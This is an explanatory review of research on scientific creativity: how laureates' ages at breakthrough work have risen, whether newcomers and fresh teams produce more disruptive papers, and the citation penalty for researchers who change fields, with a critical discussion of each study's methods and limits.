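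## At what age and career stage do scientists do breakthrough work?

The first Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work at an average age of about 37. For prize-winning work done after 1985, the average was between 45 and 50, depending on the field. The pattern is less clear for ordinary papers. Biomedical researchers take up new ideas most readily in about the first decade of their careers, and the disruption scores of scientists' papers fall over a career. But a physicist's most-cited paper is as likely to be her last as her first.

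These findings bear on the "very young" half of Kuhn's claim but are weak evidence about the "very new" half, because most young researchers trained in the field they work in and so are not outsiders.

### The ageing of prize-winning work

The economists Benjamin Jones and Bruce Weinberg collected the best-known data on the age at which scientists do breakthrough work for *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*. They used historical and biographical sources to work out when each of the 525 winners of the Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine from 1901 to 2008 did the prize-winning work. Age at the time of the prize would have been misleading, because laureates received it about 17 years after the work on average, according to *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates*.

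| Field | Average age, work before 1905 | Average age, work after 1985 | Rise in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 | 13.4 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 | 7.4 |

Scientists under 30 did about a fifth of prize-winning work at the start of the twentieth century and almost none by the end. In chemistry, the share done before age 40 fell from 66% in 1900 to nearly zero in 2000.

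Physics laureates did their prize-winning work at increasingly young ages in the early twentieth century, and later at older ages. The share who did it by 30 peaked at 31% in 1923, and the share who did it by 40 peaked at 78% in 1934. Physicists were developing quantum mechanics in those years. Werner Heisenberg worked out his first version of the theory at 23, and Wolfgang Pauli and Paul Dirac did prize-winning work at 25 and 26. By 2000, the share of laureates who did their winning work by 40 had fallen to 19%.

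Age also varies widely among laureates. Fixed differences between the three fields account for about 2.5% of the variation and changes over time within each field for another 12%, so field and period leave most of it unexplained. Jones and Weinberg found that changes in the population's age structure could not account for the decline in early achievement. Wray's objection to lists of young geniuses, that the young were a large share of all scientists, therefore doesn't explain the trend.

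### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Jones (2009) had already proposed a reason for such a shift: as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. People can respond by studying longer, which delays their first original work, or by specializing more narrowly, which makes them more dependent on teams.

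The same idea can explain the young physicists of the 1920s. If a new theory makes much of the old knowledge less useful, newcomers can reach the research frontier sooner. Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination at 21 because he knew so little classical electromagnetism, but this didn't hold him back. To test the idea more widely, Jones and Weinberg took the 100 most-cited papers of each year in each field and measured how old their references were, compared with those in other sciences. Top physics papers relied most on recent work around 1935, close to when achievement by young physicists peaked. Individual physicists also shifted towards newer references during their careers, so the change didn't come only from new recruits.

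Theorists did their prize-winning work 4.4 years earlier than experimenters on average, and theory's share of prize-winning physics peaked in 1933, at 46%. But the age shifts in physics also appear within each group.

Longer schooling seems to explain only a little of the rise in age. Laureates who earned their highest degree a year later did their prizewinning work about 0.3 years later on average. At that rate, even five more years of study would account for only a year and a half of the 13-year rise in physics. The burden of learning could continue after the doctorate, which this measure would miss.

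Later access to grants is another possible cause. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) notes that researchers with PhDs got their first grant as head of a project from the US National Institutes of Health at an average age of 34.3 in 1970 and 41.7 in 2004. Someone who can't run her own laboratory until 42 may do her best work late even if she knew enough at 30. Jones and Weinberg do not claim to have identified the cause. In *Creative Careers*, a study of Nobel-winning economists, Weinberg and David Galenson found that many peaked well before 30, which fits badly with theories that treat a career as a long investment in skills.

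If Jones is right, outsiders are at a disadvantage in most fields, because they have to learn a second field on top of their own. Heisenberg was ignorant of some of the old physics, but he isn't a counterexample, because he had studied atomic theory under Arnold Sommerfeld, one of its leading figures.

### What the prizes leave out

The wait between prizewinning work and the Nobel has grown from about 10 years in the 1920s to about 25 in the 2000s, according to research reviewed in *From North American hegemony to global competition for scientific leadership?* Jones and Weinberg used laureates' ages when they did the work, so the longer wait doesn't directly raise the ages they report. It does affect which scientists are in their data.

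The committees don't choose people who have died. With a 25-year wait, someone who makes a discovery at 35 has to live to 60 to be chosen, and someone who makes it at 65 has to live to 90. Long waits therefore exclude late achievers, so the real rise in age could be larger than the table shows.

The most recent data have the opposite problem. Work from the 1990s could count only if a committee had recognised it by 2008, and theories often have to wait for an experiment to confirm them. Peter Higgs was 35 when he predicted the particle now named after him, in 1964, and he won the prize in 2013, after physicists had found it. If similar theoretical work from recent decades is still waiting, the average age for those decades will be too high, because theorists tend to do their prize-winning work younger. The recent averages also rest on few people, and the one for physics has a margin of error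 of about six years either way.

The average age is lower when winners are grouped by the year of the award. *The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States* found that biomedical laureates who won between 1980 and 2010 were 41 on average at their key publication, compared with 45 in the table. The two figures are compatible because many of those winners had done the work in the 1960s and 1970s.

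The ages also depend on who gets the credit, as with the discovery of oxygen. Jocelyn Bell, a 24-year-old doctoral student, noticed the first pulsar in 1967, but the Nobel Prize went to her supervisor, Antony Hewish, who was 43 at the time of the discovery, and to a senior colleague. However, Jones and Weinberg found similar shifts in physics when they used sources other than the Nobel Prize.

### Who tries out new ideas?

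Prizes cover a few hundred people, but Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, analysed the text of 20 million biomedical articles. Their program found common phrases of one to three words in titles and abstracts and dated each by its first appearance (Physics Today, *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas*, 2015). On this measure, a paper that mentioned the "polymerase chain reaction" in 1988, soon after biologists began using it to copy DNA, would count as trying out a new idea, but one that mentioned it in 2008 would not.

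Researchers early in their careers were more likely to use new phrases. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reports that this tendency peaked a few years after a researcher's first paper and then declined, and that the study measured career age, not physical age. The papers most likely to try newer ideas had a young first author and a more experienced last author. In biomedicine, that usually means a student or junior researcher working in a professor's laboratory, who is very much an insider to the field. Packalen and Bhattacharya concluded that funders should support young researchers, but warned against "unconditional idolatry of youth".

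The measure is based on early use of new ideas, so the inventor of a technique scores the same as a student who adopts it a year later. It also covers only phrases that became common, so it doesn't show who tried out ideas that went nowhere.

### Any paper could be the best one

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. The study followed 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first published paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale forced him to retire.

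A physicist's most-cited paper usually came in the first 20 years of their career. To find out why, Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers but kept the publication dates. The shuffled careers had the same pattern, so the early peak came from physicists publishing more papers in those years, not from doing better work then. If a physicist writes 30 papers in her first decade, 20 in her second and 10 in her third, the chances that her top paper falls in the first, second and third decades are a half, a third and a sixth.

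Sinatra and colleagues also estimated how well each scientist turns projects into cited papers, apart from luck. This estimate barely changed with experience. Among 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the difference between the first and second halves of the career was no larger than chance would produce in 95% of cases.

This could explain part of the rise in laureates' ages. If scientists now start later and keep publishing for longer, their best papers will tend to come later even though no single paper's odds have changed. But a scientist's most-cited paper is seldom a breakthrough. Only 5% of the physicists ever wrote a paper that received 200 or more citations in ten years. The main sample leaves out people who quit research early, although the rule held when the researchers relaxed the criteria for inclusion.

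### Falling disruption, rising novelty

The largest study of career age is *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation*, by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans (*Science*, May 2026). They tracked 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020 and had at least three publications, according to the University of Chicago's account, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer 2026).

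Scientists' papers became more novel and less disruptive as their careers went on. According to the critique by Larrègue and Gingras, 64,385 scientists with careers of 40 years or more began with about a 25% chance of writing a paper in the top 10% for disruption, and that chance fell sharply in all seven broad fields. Wu said in the University of Pittsburgh's Pittwire that ageing scientists "are just creative differently".

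Scientists' references also got older, by about one month per year of career, which the researchers call the nostalgia effect. An earlier version of the work, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), used a somewhat different sample and found that the average reference went from eight years old to twelve over a 40-year career, a faster rise than in the literature as a whole. Mathematicians cited the oldest work and computer scientists the newest. References aged faster for people who wrote their most-cited paper in their first five years, and more slowly for people who changed institutions or topics or worked with younger colleagues.

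The work a scientist cites most often typically came out about two years before her own first paper. A young scientist forms attachments to whatever people in her field found exciting while she was a student, and these look fresh because the work is recent. Kuhn described a different process, in which newcomers have little commitment to a field's existing ideas. Someone who arrives from another field at 45 brings older attachments, to the literature of the field she left.

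The researchers think the causes are partly social. Senior scientists spend more time on administration and reviewing, so they have less time to read. They also influence other people's references. The team compared preprints with the published versions and found that reviewers had pushed authors towards citing older work. The researchers recommend more independent funding for young researchers, more projects led by early-career scientists, and easier moves between institutions.

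### Do people change, or do different people stay?

Park Jonghwa, a biomedical engineer at South Korea's Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology, objected in Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?* that older scientists may seem more conservative only because the disruptive ones leave academia earlier.

The 64,385 scientists with long careers all stayed in research, so departures cannot explain why their scores fell. But they are about half of one percent of the full sample, and universities may have kept them because they started well. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 scientists write a highly disruptive early paper, and that 40% of those 100 stay in research, compared with 20% of the rest. Of the 220 who stay, 40 (18%) will have written such a paper. If their later papers succeed at the ordinary rate of 10%, their success rate will seem to fall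 from 18% to 10% although the scientists themselves have not changed.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. Sinatra and colleagues found that the impact of early papers had only a slight effect on who stayed in academia. This kind of selection should also cause a drop near the start of a career, not a decades-long decline.

*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (Fang and Evans, 2025) found that most "disruptive" citations come from papers that use a work as a ready-made tool or result, often in a distant field, without engaging with the research around it. A falling disruption score may therefore mean that older scientists write fewer widely reusable papers, not that they overturn fewer ideas. Evans also co-wrote the *Science* study.

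### The end of mandatory retirement

The boldest claim in the *Science* study is that ending mandatory retirement caused American scientists to cite older literature. American universities could make professors retire at 70 until the end of 1993, when an exemption in the age-discrimination law expired. (Steimer wrongly attributes the change to a Supreme Court ruling.) If older scientists hold on to older ideas, keeping more of them should make a country's references older. The researchers tested this by comparing the United States with the United Kingdom, which made no such change at the time.

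Larrègue and Gingras found this unconvincing. The difference between the countries was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, and it was about 0.3 years. References had been getting older in both countries long before 1994, with no visible jump afterwards. In the study's data, the two countries began to diverge around 1989, five years before the reform. In another database, the Web of Science, the two countries hardly differ. The average reference between 1995 and 2024 was 10 years old in American papers and 9.9 in British ones.

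The effect is small, but it is still too large to come only from the older professors' own references. If professors who would otherwise have retired made up 2% of American authors by 1999, and their careers were 30 years longer than average, they would raise the average career age by 0.6 years. At one month of reference age per career year, the average reference would get about 0.6 months older, a sixth of the estimated effect. The rest would have to come from the professors' influence on their colleagues, which the researchers argue for, or from something unrelated to retirement.

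Larrègue and Gingras add that France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire, yet none of them has higher disruption scores than the United States. This argument is weaker than their others because it relies on the same set of country scores that they reject because it ranks Iraq and Nigeria first. It still counts against anyone who trusts the scores and wants to bring back mandatory retirement.

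The study also had no direct measure of age. The researchers assumed that the reform had made the American workforce older, and they inferred each person's age from the date of their first publication. This is common practice. The economist Matt Clancy notes in *Age and the Impact of Innovations* that Yu and coauthors did the same in another study of age and citations. The method works well enough for people who start research in their twenties and stay in one field. But a doctor who begins research at 45 has the same career age as a new graduate of 27, and a physicist who moved into biology last year after 20 years in physics counts as experienced despite being new to the field.

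### Does any study separate age from years in the field?

The closest study is *The Longevity of Innovation*, by Lin, Wu, Zak Risha and Erin Leahey. It measures how quickly each scientist added new fields as they published more papers, using the formula F ~ N^β, where F is the number of fields, N is the number of papers and β is the rate of exploration. Herbert Simon, who worked on psychology, economics, computing and philosophy, has a β of 0.72, so ten times as many papers meant about five times as many fields. For Giovanni Abbiendi, a physicist who kept to a few subjects, β is 0.23 and the same increase in papers meant only 1.7 times as many fields.

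The researchers then divided 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years into four equal groups by β. The chance of writing a paper in the top 5% for disruption declined with career age in every group. But the scientists who explored most had a higher chance at every stage than those who explored least, and late in their careers they did about as well as those who explored least had done at the start. The scientists who explored most also published fewer papers.

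This is some evidence that aging alone doesn't explain the decline, and it fits Kuhn's idea that newcomers are less committed to a field's rules. However, the explorers were already ahead in their first years, before they had changed fields, so changing fields can't explain that part of the gap. That early lead may reflect the kind of person who explores, or how they work, since explorers wrote more papers alone and small teams tend to score higher on disruption. β also describes a whole career, so it labels a scientist's first paper by what she did over the next 40 years.

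A cleaner test would record, for every paper, the years since the author's first publication and the years since their first publication in that paper's field. Researchers could then compare scientists of the same career age who had spent different amounts of time in the field. None of these studies does this. The two numbers are identical for anyone who never changes fields, so even a very large study can only learn which one matters from scientists who moved.

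## Do teams with newcomers produce more original research?

Papers by people who have never published before, or who have never worked together, tend to score higher on the disruption index. These papers aren't cited more, and in several fields the highest-impact journals publish a smaller share of newcomers than lower-impact journals do. Nobody has yet shown that the newcomers make the papers disruptive.

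Researchers who study teams have defined newcomers as people new to a journal, to their co-authors or to publishing. None of these definitions requires training in another field, so the results are only indirect evidence for or against Kuhn's claim about people "very new" to a field.

### Newcomers and repeat partners

Guimerà, Uzzi and colleagues (2005), in *Team Assembly Mechanisms Determine Collaboration Network Structure and Team Performance*, modelled how people in a creative field form teams. The model adds members one at a time and has two main settings:

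- p is the chance that the next member is an incumbent, someone who already belongs to the field's network of collaborators. Otherwise the next member is a newcomer.
- q is the chance that, once a team has an incumbent, the next incumbent is a past collaborator of one already on the team. Otherwise the model picks any incumbent at random.

If p is 0.5, a team of four will have two newcomers on average. If q is 0.8 and the team has exactly two incumbents, there is at least an 80% chance that they have worked together before.

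The researchers estimated p and q from 2,258 Broadway musicals and about 89,000 papers in four sciences. On Broadway and in social psychology, economics and ecology, p was between 0.52 and 0.59, so newcomers filled more than 40% of the places. q was between 0.73 and 0.78. Astronomers relied more on experienced people (p = 0.76) and on past partners (q = 0.82).

Guimerà and colleagues compared journals within each science by impact factor, the average number of citations that a journal's recent papers receive. In social psychology, economics and ecology, journals with a higher impact factor had a higher p and a lower q. Newcomers filled 44% of the places in the top social psychology journal, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, and 74% in the bottom one. In astronomy, neither p nor q was related to impact factor.

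So the teams in the better journals tended to combine experienced people who had not worked together before. In three sciences, impact rose with the share of incumbents. Guimerà and colleagues found no optimal mix of incumbents and newcomers when they compared journals, though they suggested that one might exist because four of the five fields had such similar values. Popular accounts give newcomers more credit. Kellogg Insight's *Teamwork Takes Center Stage* describes the research as showing how creative teams come to have the optimal number of experienced people and newcomers.

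They attribute the benefit of incumbents partly to connections, since a well-connected author can draw on more of what the field knows. When p is low, the model produces many small, isolated groups of collaborators. As p rises past a tipping point, most of these groups join into one large network. In the top social psychology journal, 75% of authors belonged to the largest network, compared with 3% in the bottom one.

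This evidence is limited because it compares only 7 journals in social psychology, 9 in economics, 10 in ecology and 6 in astronomy. The researchers also built a separate network for each journal, so a professor who publishes in a journal for the first time counts as a newcomer. A high p may therefore mean only that leading journals keep publishing the same people.

The comparison left out Broadway musicals because they have no impact factor. *Collaboration and Creativity* (Uzzi and Spiro, 2005) examined the financial and artistic success of musicals made between 1945 and 1989. Success rose as the artists' network became more of a "small world", in which short chains of acquaintances link close-knit groups, but fell once the network passed a threshold. That result concerns the whole community of artists and doesn't show how many newcomers a show should hire.

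### Teams whose members have never worked together

Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *The critical role of fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research*, scored individual papers rather than journals. They used 482,566 papers that the American Physical Society published between 1893 and 2010 and defined a team's freshness as the share of its members who had never published with anyone else on the team.

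Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev write a paper. Ana and Ben have published together before, but Chloe and Dev have never published with anyone on the team. Two of the four are fresh, so the team's freshness is 0.5. If Chloe and Dev had also published together, freshness would be 0, even though four of the six pairs would still be working together for the first time. If no two of them had published together, freshness would be 1.

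Disruption rose with the share of fresh members in teams of two, four and eight. Once Zeng and colleagues accounted for that share, the number of new pairs had almost no further association with a paper's disruption. In the example, bringing in Chloe and Dev as strangers would matter more for disruption than introducing two established pairs to each other.

Fresh teams' papers also had a broader influence. To measure this, the researchers put the papers citing a work in date order and calculated the share of neighbouring pairs with no other reference in common. If four papers cite the work, there are three neighbouring pairs, and if one pair shares no other reference, the score is 1/3. They call this multidisciplinary impact, but the calculation doesn't use disciplines. Two specialists in the same subject whose papers share no other reference count the same as a physicist and a biologist.

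Large teams usually score lower on disruption than small ones, as Wu and colleagues had found. Among completely fresh teams, however, disruption rose with size. Zeng and colleagues suggest that large teams may look less original partly because so few of them are fresh. Completely fresh teams made up 54% of two-author teams, compared with 4.6% of eight-author teams. Only about 320 of the 6,965 eight-author papers came from completely fresh teams, so the result for large teams rests on a small and unusual group.

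Papers by fresh teams received fewer citations in their first ten years, but the gap disappeared when the researchers compared teams whose members had published similar numbers of papers.

A completely fresh team can still consist of veterans of the field. The researchers found that among equally fresh teams, those with a higher average career age produced less disruptive work. In a later version of the study, they also compared teams with similar career ages, and teams whose members' research interests differed to a similar degree. Fresher teams still produced more disruptive work, so youth or a mix of specialties probably doesn't fully explain the link.

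Zeng and colleagues state that they found correlations and cannot tell whether the fresh team or the original idea came first. They still advised funders to encourage fresh teams in the 2020 preprint, but dropped that advice from the journal version.

### Teams of first-time authors

In the revised version of *Beginner's Charm*, Kamal and Baten (2025) analysed 29 million articles published between 1941 and 2020 and ranked them by disruption. They classed authors as beginners (no earlier publications), early-career (1 to 10 years since their first publication) or senior (11 years or more).

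Papers with a larger share of beginners tended to be more disruptive. The correlation was 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the rankings. The median paper written only by beginners was at the 70th percentile for disruption, compared with the 51st for papers written only by senior authors. Both groups include single-author papers. The correlation was positive in all 19 broad disciplines and in every decade, and it grew from 0.04 in the 1940s to 0.14 in the 2010s.

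Beginners who worked with more experienced colleagues did best when those colleagues were early-career. When beginners made up half the team, the median paper was at the 63rd percentile if the other half were early-career and at the 56th if they were senior. Teams also scored higher when the experienced members had written disruptive papers before. No mixture did as well as beginners alone.

Beginner-heavy teams also cited more unusual combinations of journals. This is useful support because it doesn't depend on how later authors cite the paper. But it seems to conflict with the finding that individual scientists' work becomes more novel as they age, possibly because Kamal and Baten scored the median pair of journals in each reference list, while other studies of novelty score the most unusual pairs. A paper with 30 conventional references and two strange ones would look conventional under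 the first method but novel under the second.

The link with citations is weaker than the study's summary suggests. Overall, papers by teams with more beginners received fewer citations. Kamal and Baten add that the highly disruptive papers among them are highly cited. They base this on the most disruptive tenth of papers, where citations rose with disruption only for teams that were more than three-quarters beginners. That compares papers by beginner-heavy teams with one another, so it doesn't show that they were cited more than equally disruptive papers by experienced teams.

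Like career age, this definition leaves out anyone who arrives from another field with prior publications. Kamal and Baten also acknowledge that they could not separate authors by physical age or by how much training they had.

### Pairing junior and senior researchers

In biomedicine, beginners look much less impressive on their own. Packalen and Bhattacharya found that the pairing quickest to take up new ideas was a beginner with a more experienced last author, whom Physics Today describes as mid-career. Single-author papers were less likely than team papers to use recent ideas, though solo authors became more likely to use them over their first 10 to 15 years. Packalen and Bhattacharya suggest that young scientists need mentors and support when they try something new.

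The two measures capture different things. Taking up a new technique early requires knowing that it exists, and often a laboratory that can run it. An experienced colleague can supply both. A student writing alone about a neglected subject may have neither, but she can still score well on disruption if later authors cite her and not the little earlier work on the subject.

Teams with a moderate average age and a moderate spread of ages seem to have the most impact. *Unveiling the dynamics of team age structure* found this pattern in an analysis of 30 million journal papers in 16 fields. The way ideas spread may be part of the reason. Cheng and Weinberg (2024), in *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, found that young innovators' ideas spread most among people close to them in the network of scientists, while mid-career innovators' ideas spread most among people further away. Young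 scientists tend to be near other young scientists, who are more open to new ideas, but mid-career scientists are better connected. A mid-career co-author might therefore get a young scientist's idea noticed without making it more original.

### Could something else explain the results?

A database can split one person's papers between two identities, making an experienced scientist look like a beginner or two longtime collaborators look like strangers. *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics* counted several million new authors a year in Microsoft Academic Graph, one of the sources of Kamal and Baten's data, and warned that some authors may have more than one identity there. If such errors were random, they would blur the difference between beginners and everyone else, and the real effect would be larger than the reported one. But a poorly kept record may have both a garbled name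 and missing references, and missing references raise the disruption score. Errors of that kind could create a false link between beginners and disruption.

Packalen and Bhattacharya dealt with the problem by repeating their analysis with only authors who had unusual names, and the results held. But their measure doesn't use references, so this check can't establish whether the problem affects studies that rely on the disruption index.

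Beginners may also cite differently. Kamal and Baten found that beginner-heavy teams cited less popular work, though it was no newer or older on average. They take this as a sign of a broader search for ideas, but citing less popular work could raise the disruption score without any difference in the ideas. Suppose ten later papers cite a student's paper. One of them also cites something on her reference list, and nine other papers cite works on that list but not her paper. Her score is (9 − 1)/19, or 0.42. Now suppose her supervisor had made her add the most famous paper in the field. Six of the ten papers cite it, including the one that already shared a reference with her, and so do 1,000 papers outside the original 19. Her score would be (4 − 6)/1,019, or about -0.002, even though her research and the papers that cite it are the same.

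A similar effect may raise the scores of fresh teams. A team that has worked together before often writes a follow-up that cites its earlier paper. Later authors then tend to cite both papers, which lowers the follow-up's score. People working together for the first time have no joint paper to follow up, although each can still cite their own earlier work. Comparing fresh teams only with established teams that were starting a new subject would show how much this matters.

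The hardest possibility to rule out is that original ideas lead scientists to form fresh teams. Suppose a group of scientists starts 100 projects, 10 of them original. Eight of the original projects need a skill that the scientists' usual partners lack, so they bring in strangers. They also bring in strangers for 36 of the 90 routine projects. Of the 44 fresh teams, 8 (18%) are doing original work, compared with 2 of the 56 established teams (4%). Fresh teams are about five times as likely to be doing original work, even though the strangers had no influence on the choice of idea. In that case, encouraging scientists to work with strangers would achieve nothing unless they already had an idea that needed a stranger's skills.

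New collaborators may also matter mainly when they come from different research communities. *Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation* (2026) reports, based on 260 million publications, that teams connecting separate communities are more disruptive, even when the teams are large.

A better test would look at changes in a team that its members did not choose. UCLA Anderson Review describes a working paper by Esposito, who studied the patents of inventors who had lost an early-career colleague and found that the loss set them back. This is closer to evidence of cause, because the loss seldom depends on how good an inventor's next idea is. Esposito attributes the effect to older inventors' knowledge going out of date and younger colleagues bringing them fresher ideas. But the collaborators who taught inventors the most were between 35 and 44, so they were much more experienced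 than most first-time authors.

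## What happens to researchers who change fields?

When researchers change fields, their next papers usually attract fewer citations. The further a scientist moves from the literature she has been using, the less likely she is to write a highly cited paper, and this is true in almost every field. But another large study found that scientists who publish far from their usual journals are unusually likely to write highly cited papers. The findings conflict partly because the studies used different definitions of a move.

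Both studies compare a paper with its authors' earlier publications, so they come closer to measuring what Kuhn meant by "very new to the field" than the studies of first-time authors and fresh teams do.

### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far each paper departs from what its author had recently been doing. They counted how often the new paper cites each journal, and how often the author's papers from the previous three years cite each journal. If N is the new list of counts and P the previous one, then

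pivot size = 1 − (N · P) / (|N| × |P|)

N · P is calculated by multiplying the two counts for each journal and adding up the results. |N| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in N, and |P| is calculated the same way from P. Pivot size is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cites none of the journals cited before.

Suppose a physicist's recent papers cite a physics journal 8 times and a chemistry journal 6 times. Her new paper cites the chemistry journal 3 times and a biology journal 4 times. The only journal on both lists is the chemistry one, so N · P is 3 × 6, or 18. |P| is √(64 + 36) = 10 and |N| is √(9 + 16) = 5. Her pivot size is 1 − 18/50, or 0.64.

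Hill and colleagues give three examples from 2020 papers on Covid-19. A virologist who had studied bat viruses and MERS, which is caused by another coronavirus, had a pivot size of 0.18. A researcher who had worked on HIV and influenza vaccines scored 0.51. A third, who had modelled crime and processes on networks, scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the epidemic.

A paper counted as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. Among 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, 7.4% of those with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. On average, papers with the smallest pivots received about 30% more citations than the norm for their field and year, and those with the largest received about 55% fewer.

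Hill and colleagues found that papers with small pivots were about three times as likely as papers with large ones to reach the top 10% by citations, and about seven times as likely to reach the top 0.1%. These results contradict the argument that outsiders do worse on average because they take bigger risks, but produce more of the very best work.

The penalty appeared in 93% of fields. The exceptions are small and may be artefacts. Several belong to the arts, where books matter more than journals. The three largest are corners of computer science, where the database treats each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so someone who publishes at the same conference every year can seem to be on the move. The penalty has also steepened over five decades, which is what one would expect if the burden of knowledge is growing. (Benjamin Jones, who proposed that idea, is one of Hill's co-authors.)

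Inventors also do worse when they change fields. Among 1.7 million US patents, those furthest from the inventor's earlier work were the least likely to be hits. They were also worth less to publicly traded companies, judging by how the share price moved on the day the patent was issued. The share price evidence is useful because investors have no reason to care about scientists' citation habits.

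Researchers can make a large pivot without changing fields. Papers that stay in an author's broad field have an average pivot size of about 0.5, compared with about 0.7 for papers that move into a new one. Hill and colleagues estimate that this difference lowers the chance of a hit by around two percentage points, a relative drop of 40%. The penalty for changing fields is much smaller than the gap in hit rates between the smallest and largest pivots.

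### Is the change of direction to blame?

Weaker researchers may change direction more often, so Hill and colleagues also compared papers by the same person. Among papers from 2005 to 2010, moving from a pivot size of 0 to 1 was associated with a drop of 7.5 percentage points in the chance of a hit across all researchers, but 4.1 points when each researcher was compared only with herself. So nearly half of the raw penalty comes from differences between people who pivot a lot and those who don't. The remaining drop is still large, since the average paper has only a 5% chance of being a hit.

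Being young doesn't seem to protect researchers from the penalty for changing fields. In one version of the analysis, the penalty was slightly higher for experienced researchers. In another, it was 5.0 points in the first three years after a first paper and 3.1 points after ten years or more, a difference that could be chance. Even researchers who were both young and new, in Kuhn's terms, faced the penalty.

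Something similar happens to people who change fields before their PhD. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) followed people who applied for a PhD in a new discipline. Universities admitted them less often, although a reference from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to have exceptional publications or citations. This is a little surprising, because if admissions committees set a higher bar for applicants from other disciplines, the ones they admitted should have been stronger than their classmates. Either the committees had judged them about right, or the difficulty of changing disciplines offset any extra ability they had.

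Comparing a scientist's papers with her own other work can still mislead, because scientists choose when to pivot. A scientist may pivot because her old subject has stopped yielding results, in which case her next papers might have done badly even if she had stayed. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that pushed scientists out of a subject.

When a journal retracts a paper, scientists who had been building on it may have to change direction. Hill and colleagues identified about 165,000 scientists who had cited someone else's paper before it was retracted, and compared them with about 163,000 who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group's pivot sizes rose by 0.025 relative to the second group's, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among the 18,505 who had cited the retracted paper more than once, and so presumably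 relied on it more, pivot size rose by 0.037 and the hit rate fell by 0.7 points.

This is decent evidence that being pushed off a subject harms researchers, but a poor measure of how much the pivot itself harms them. A fall of 0.4 points for a shift of 0.025 implies a fall of 16 points for a full pivot, four times the estimate from comparing people with themselves. Forced moves may do more harm than chosen ones, since people who choose to move often have an idea to pursue. But a retraction could also hurt researchers directly, for example by casting doubt on their other work on the subject.

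A smaller test gives some reason to suspect that the event that prompts a pivot also harms researchers directly. In 2015 a large project tried to repeat 100 psychology studies, and 64 of them failed to replicate. Hill and colleagues found that 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the failed studies had pivot sizes 0.014 higher afterwards and a hit rate 1.5 points lower. By the same arithmetic, a full pivot would cut the chance of a hit by more than 100 points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, so luck may explain it, but the pivot can't explain the whole drop.

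*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) studied American scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China and who found it harder to win funding as relations between the two countries worsened. These scientists tended to change topics, and their citation impact fell for a sustained period. Again, losing funding could have lowered their impact whether or not they changed topics.

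Covid-19, by contrast, drew researchers into a new field. About 95,500 papers on it appeared in 2020 alone, many by people who had never worked on anything close to it. The papers were too new to judge by citations, so Hill and colleagues looked at how often the journals that accepted them had published highly cited papers. Researchers whose Covid work was furthest from their earlier research still tended to publish in journals with fewer highly cited papers. Covid teams had 1.5 more members than was usual in their fields, and more of the members were new to one another. Larger teams and new co-authors were associated with greater impact, but neither they nor having a grant eliminated the penalty.

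The penalty was less consistent across fields for Covid papers, however. It appeared in 59.5% of the fields with enough papers to test, compared with 89.5% for other papers from the same year. Some of those fields had as few as 20 Covid papers, and in samples that small, chance alone will often reverse the direction of a result. Distance may also matter less when the subject is new to everyone.

### Unusual sources need a familiar core

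One explanation for the penalty is that people who pivot get the balance of old and new wrong. The idea comes from *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013), a study of which journals 17.9 million papers cited together. It compared how often each pair of journals appeared in the same reference list with how often it would if citations were shuffled at random. A pair's z-score is the actual count minus the expected count, divided by the standard deviation across the shuffles. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a score of 21.55 with *Experientia*, a common partner, and -17.67 with *Life Sciences*, a rare one.

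Each paper has many such pairs. Uzzi and colleagues called a paper conventional if its median pair scored higher than the median pair of most papers. They called a paper novel if its 10th-percentile pair, near the unusual end, scored below zero. They defined hits as the top 5% of all papers by citations over eight years.

| Typical pairs of sources | Some unusual pairs | No unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
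| Highly conventional | 9.11% hits | 5.82% hits |
| Less conventional | 5.33% hits | 2.05% hits |

The most successful papers were mostly very conventional but had a few unusual sources, a combination found in only 6.7% of papers. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, found the same relationship in a different database of almost 38 million papers, so the finding doesn't depend on one company's records.

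Newton and Darwin seem to have understood this. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented his laws of gravitation using accepted geometry rather than the calculus he had invented, and that Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with the breeding of dogs, cattle and birds.

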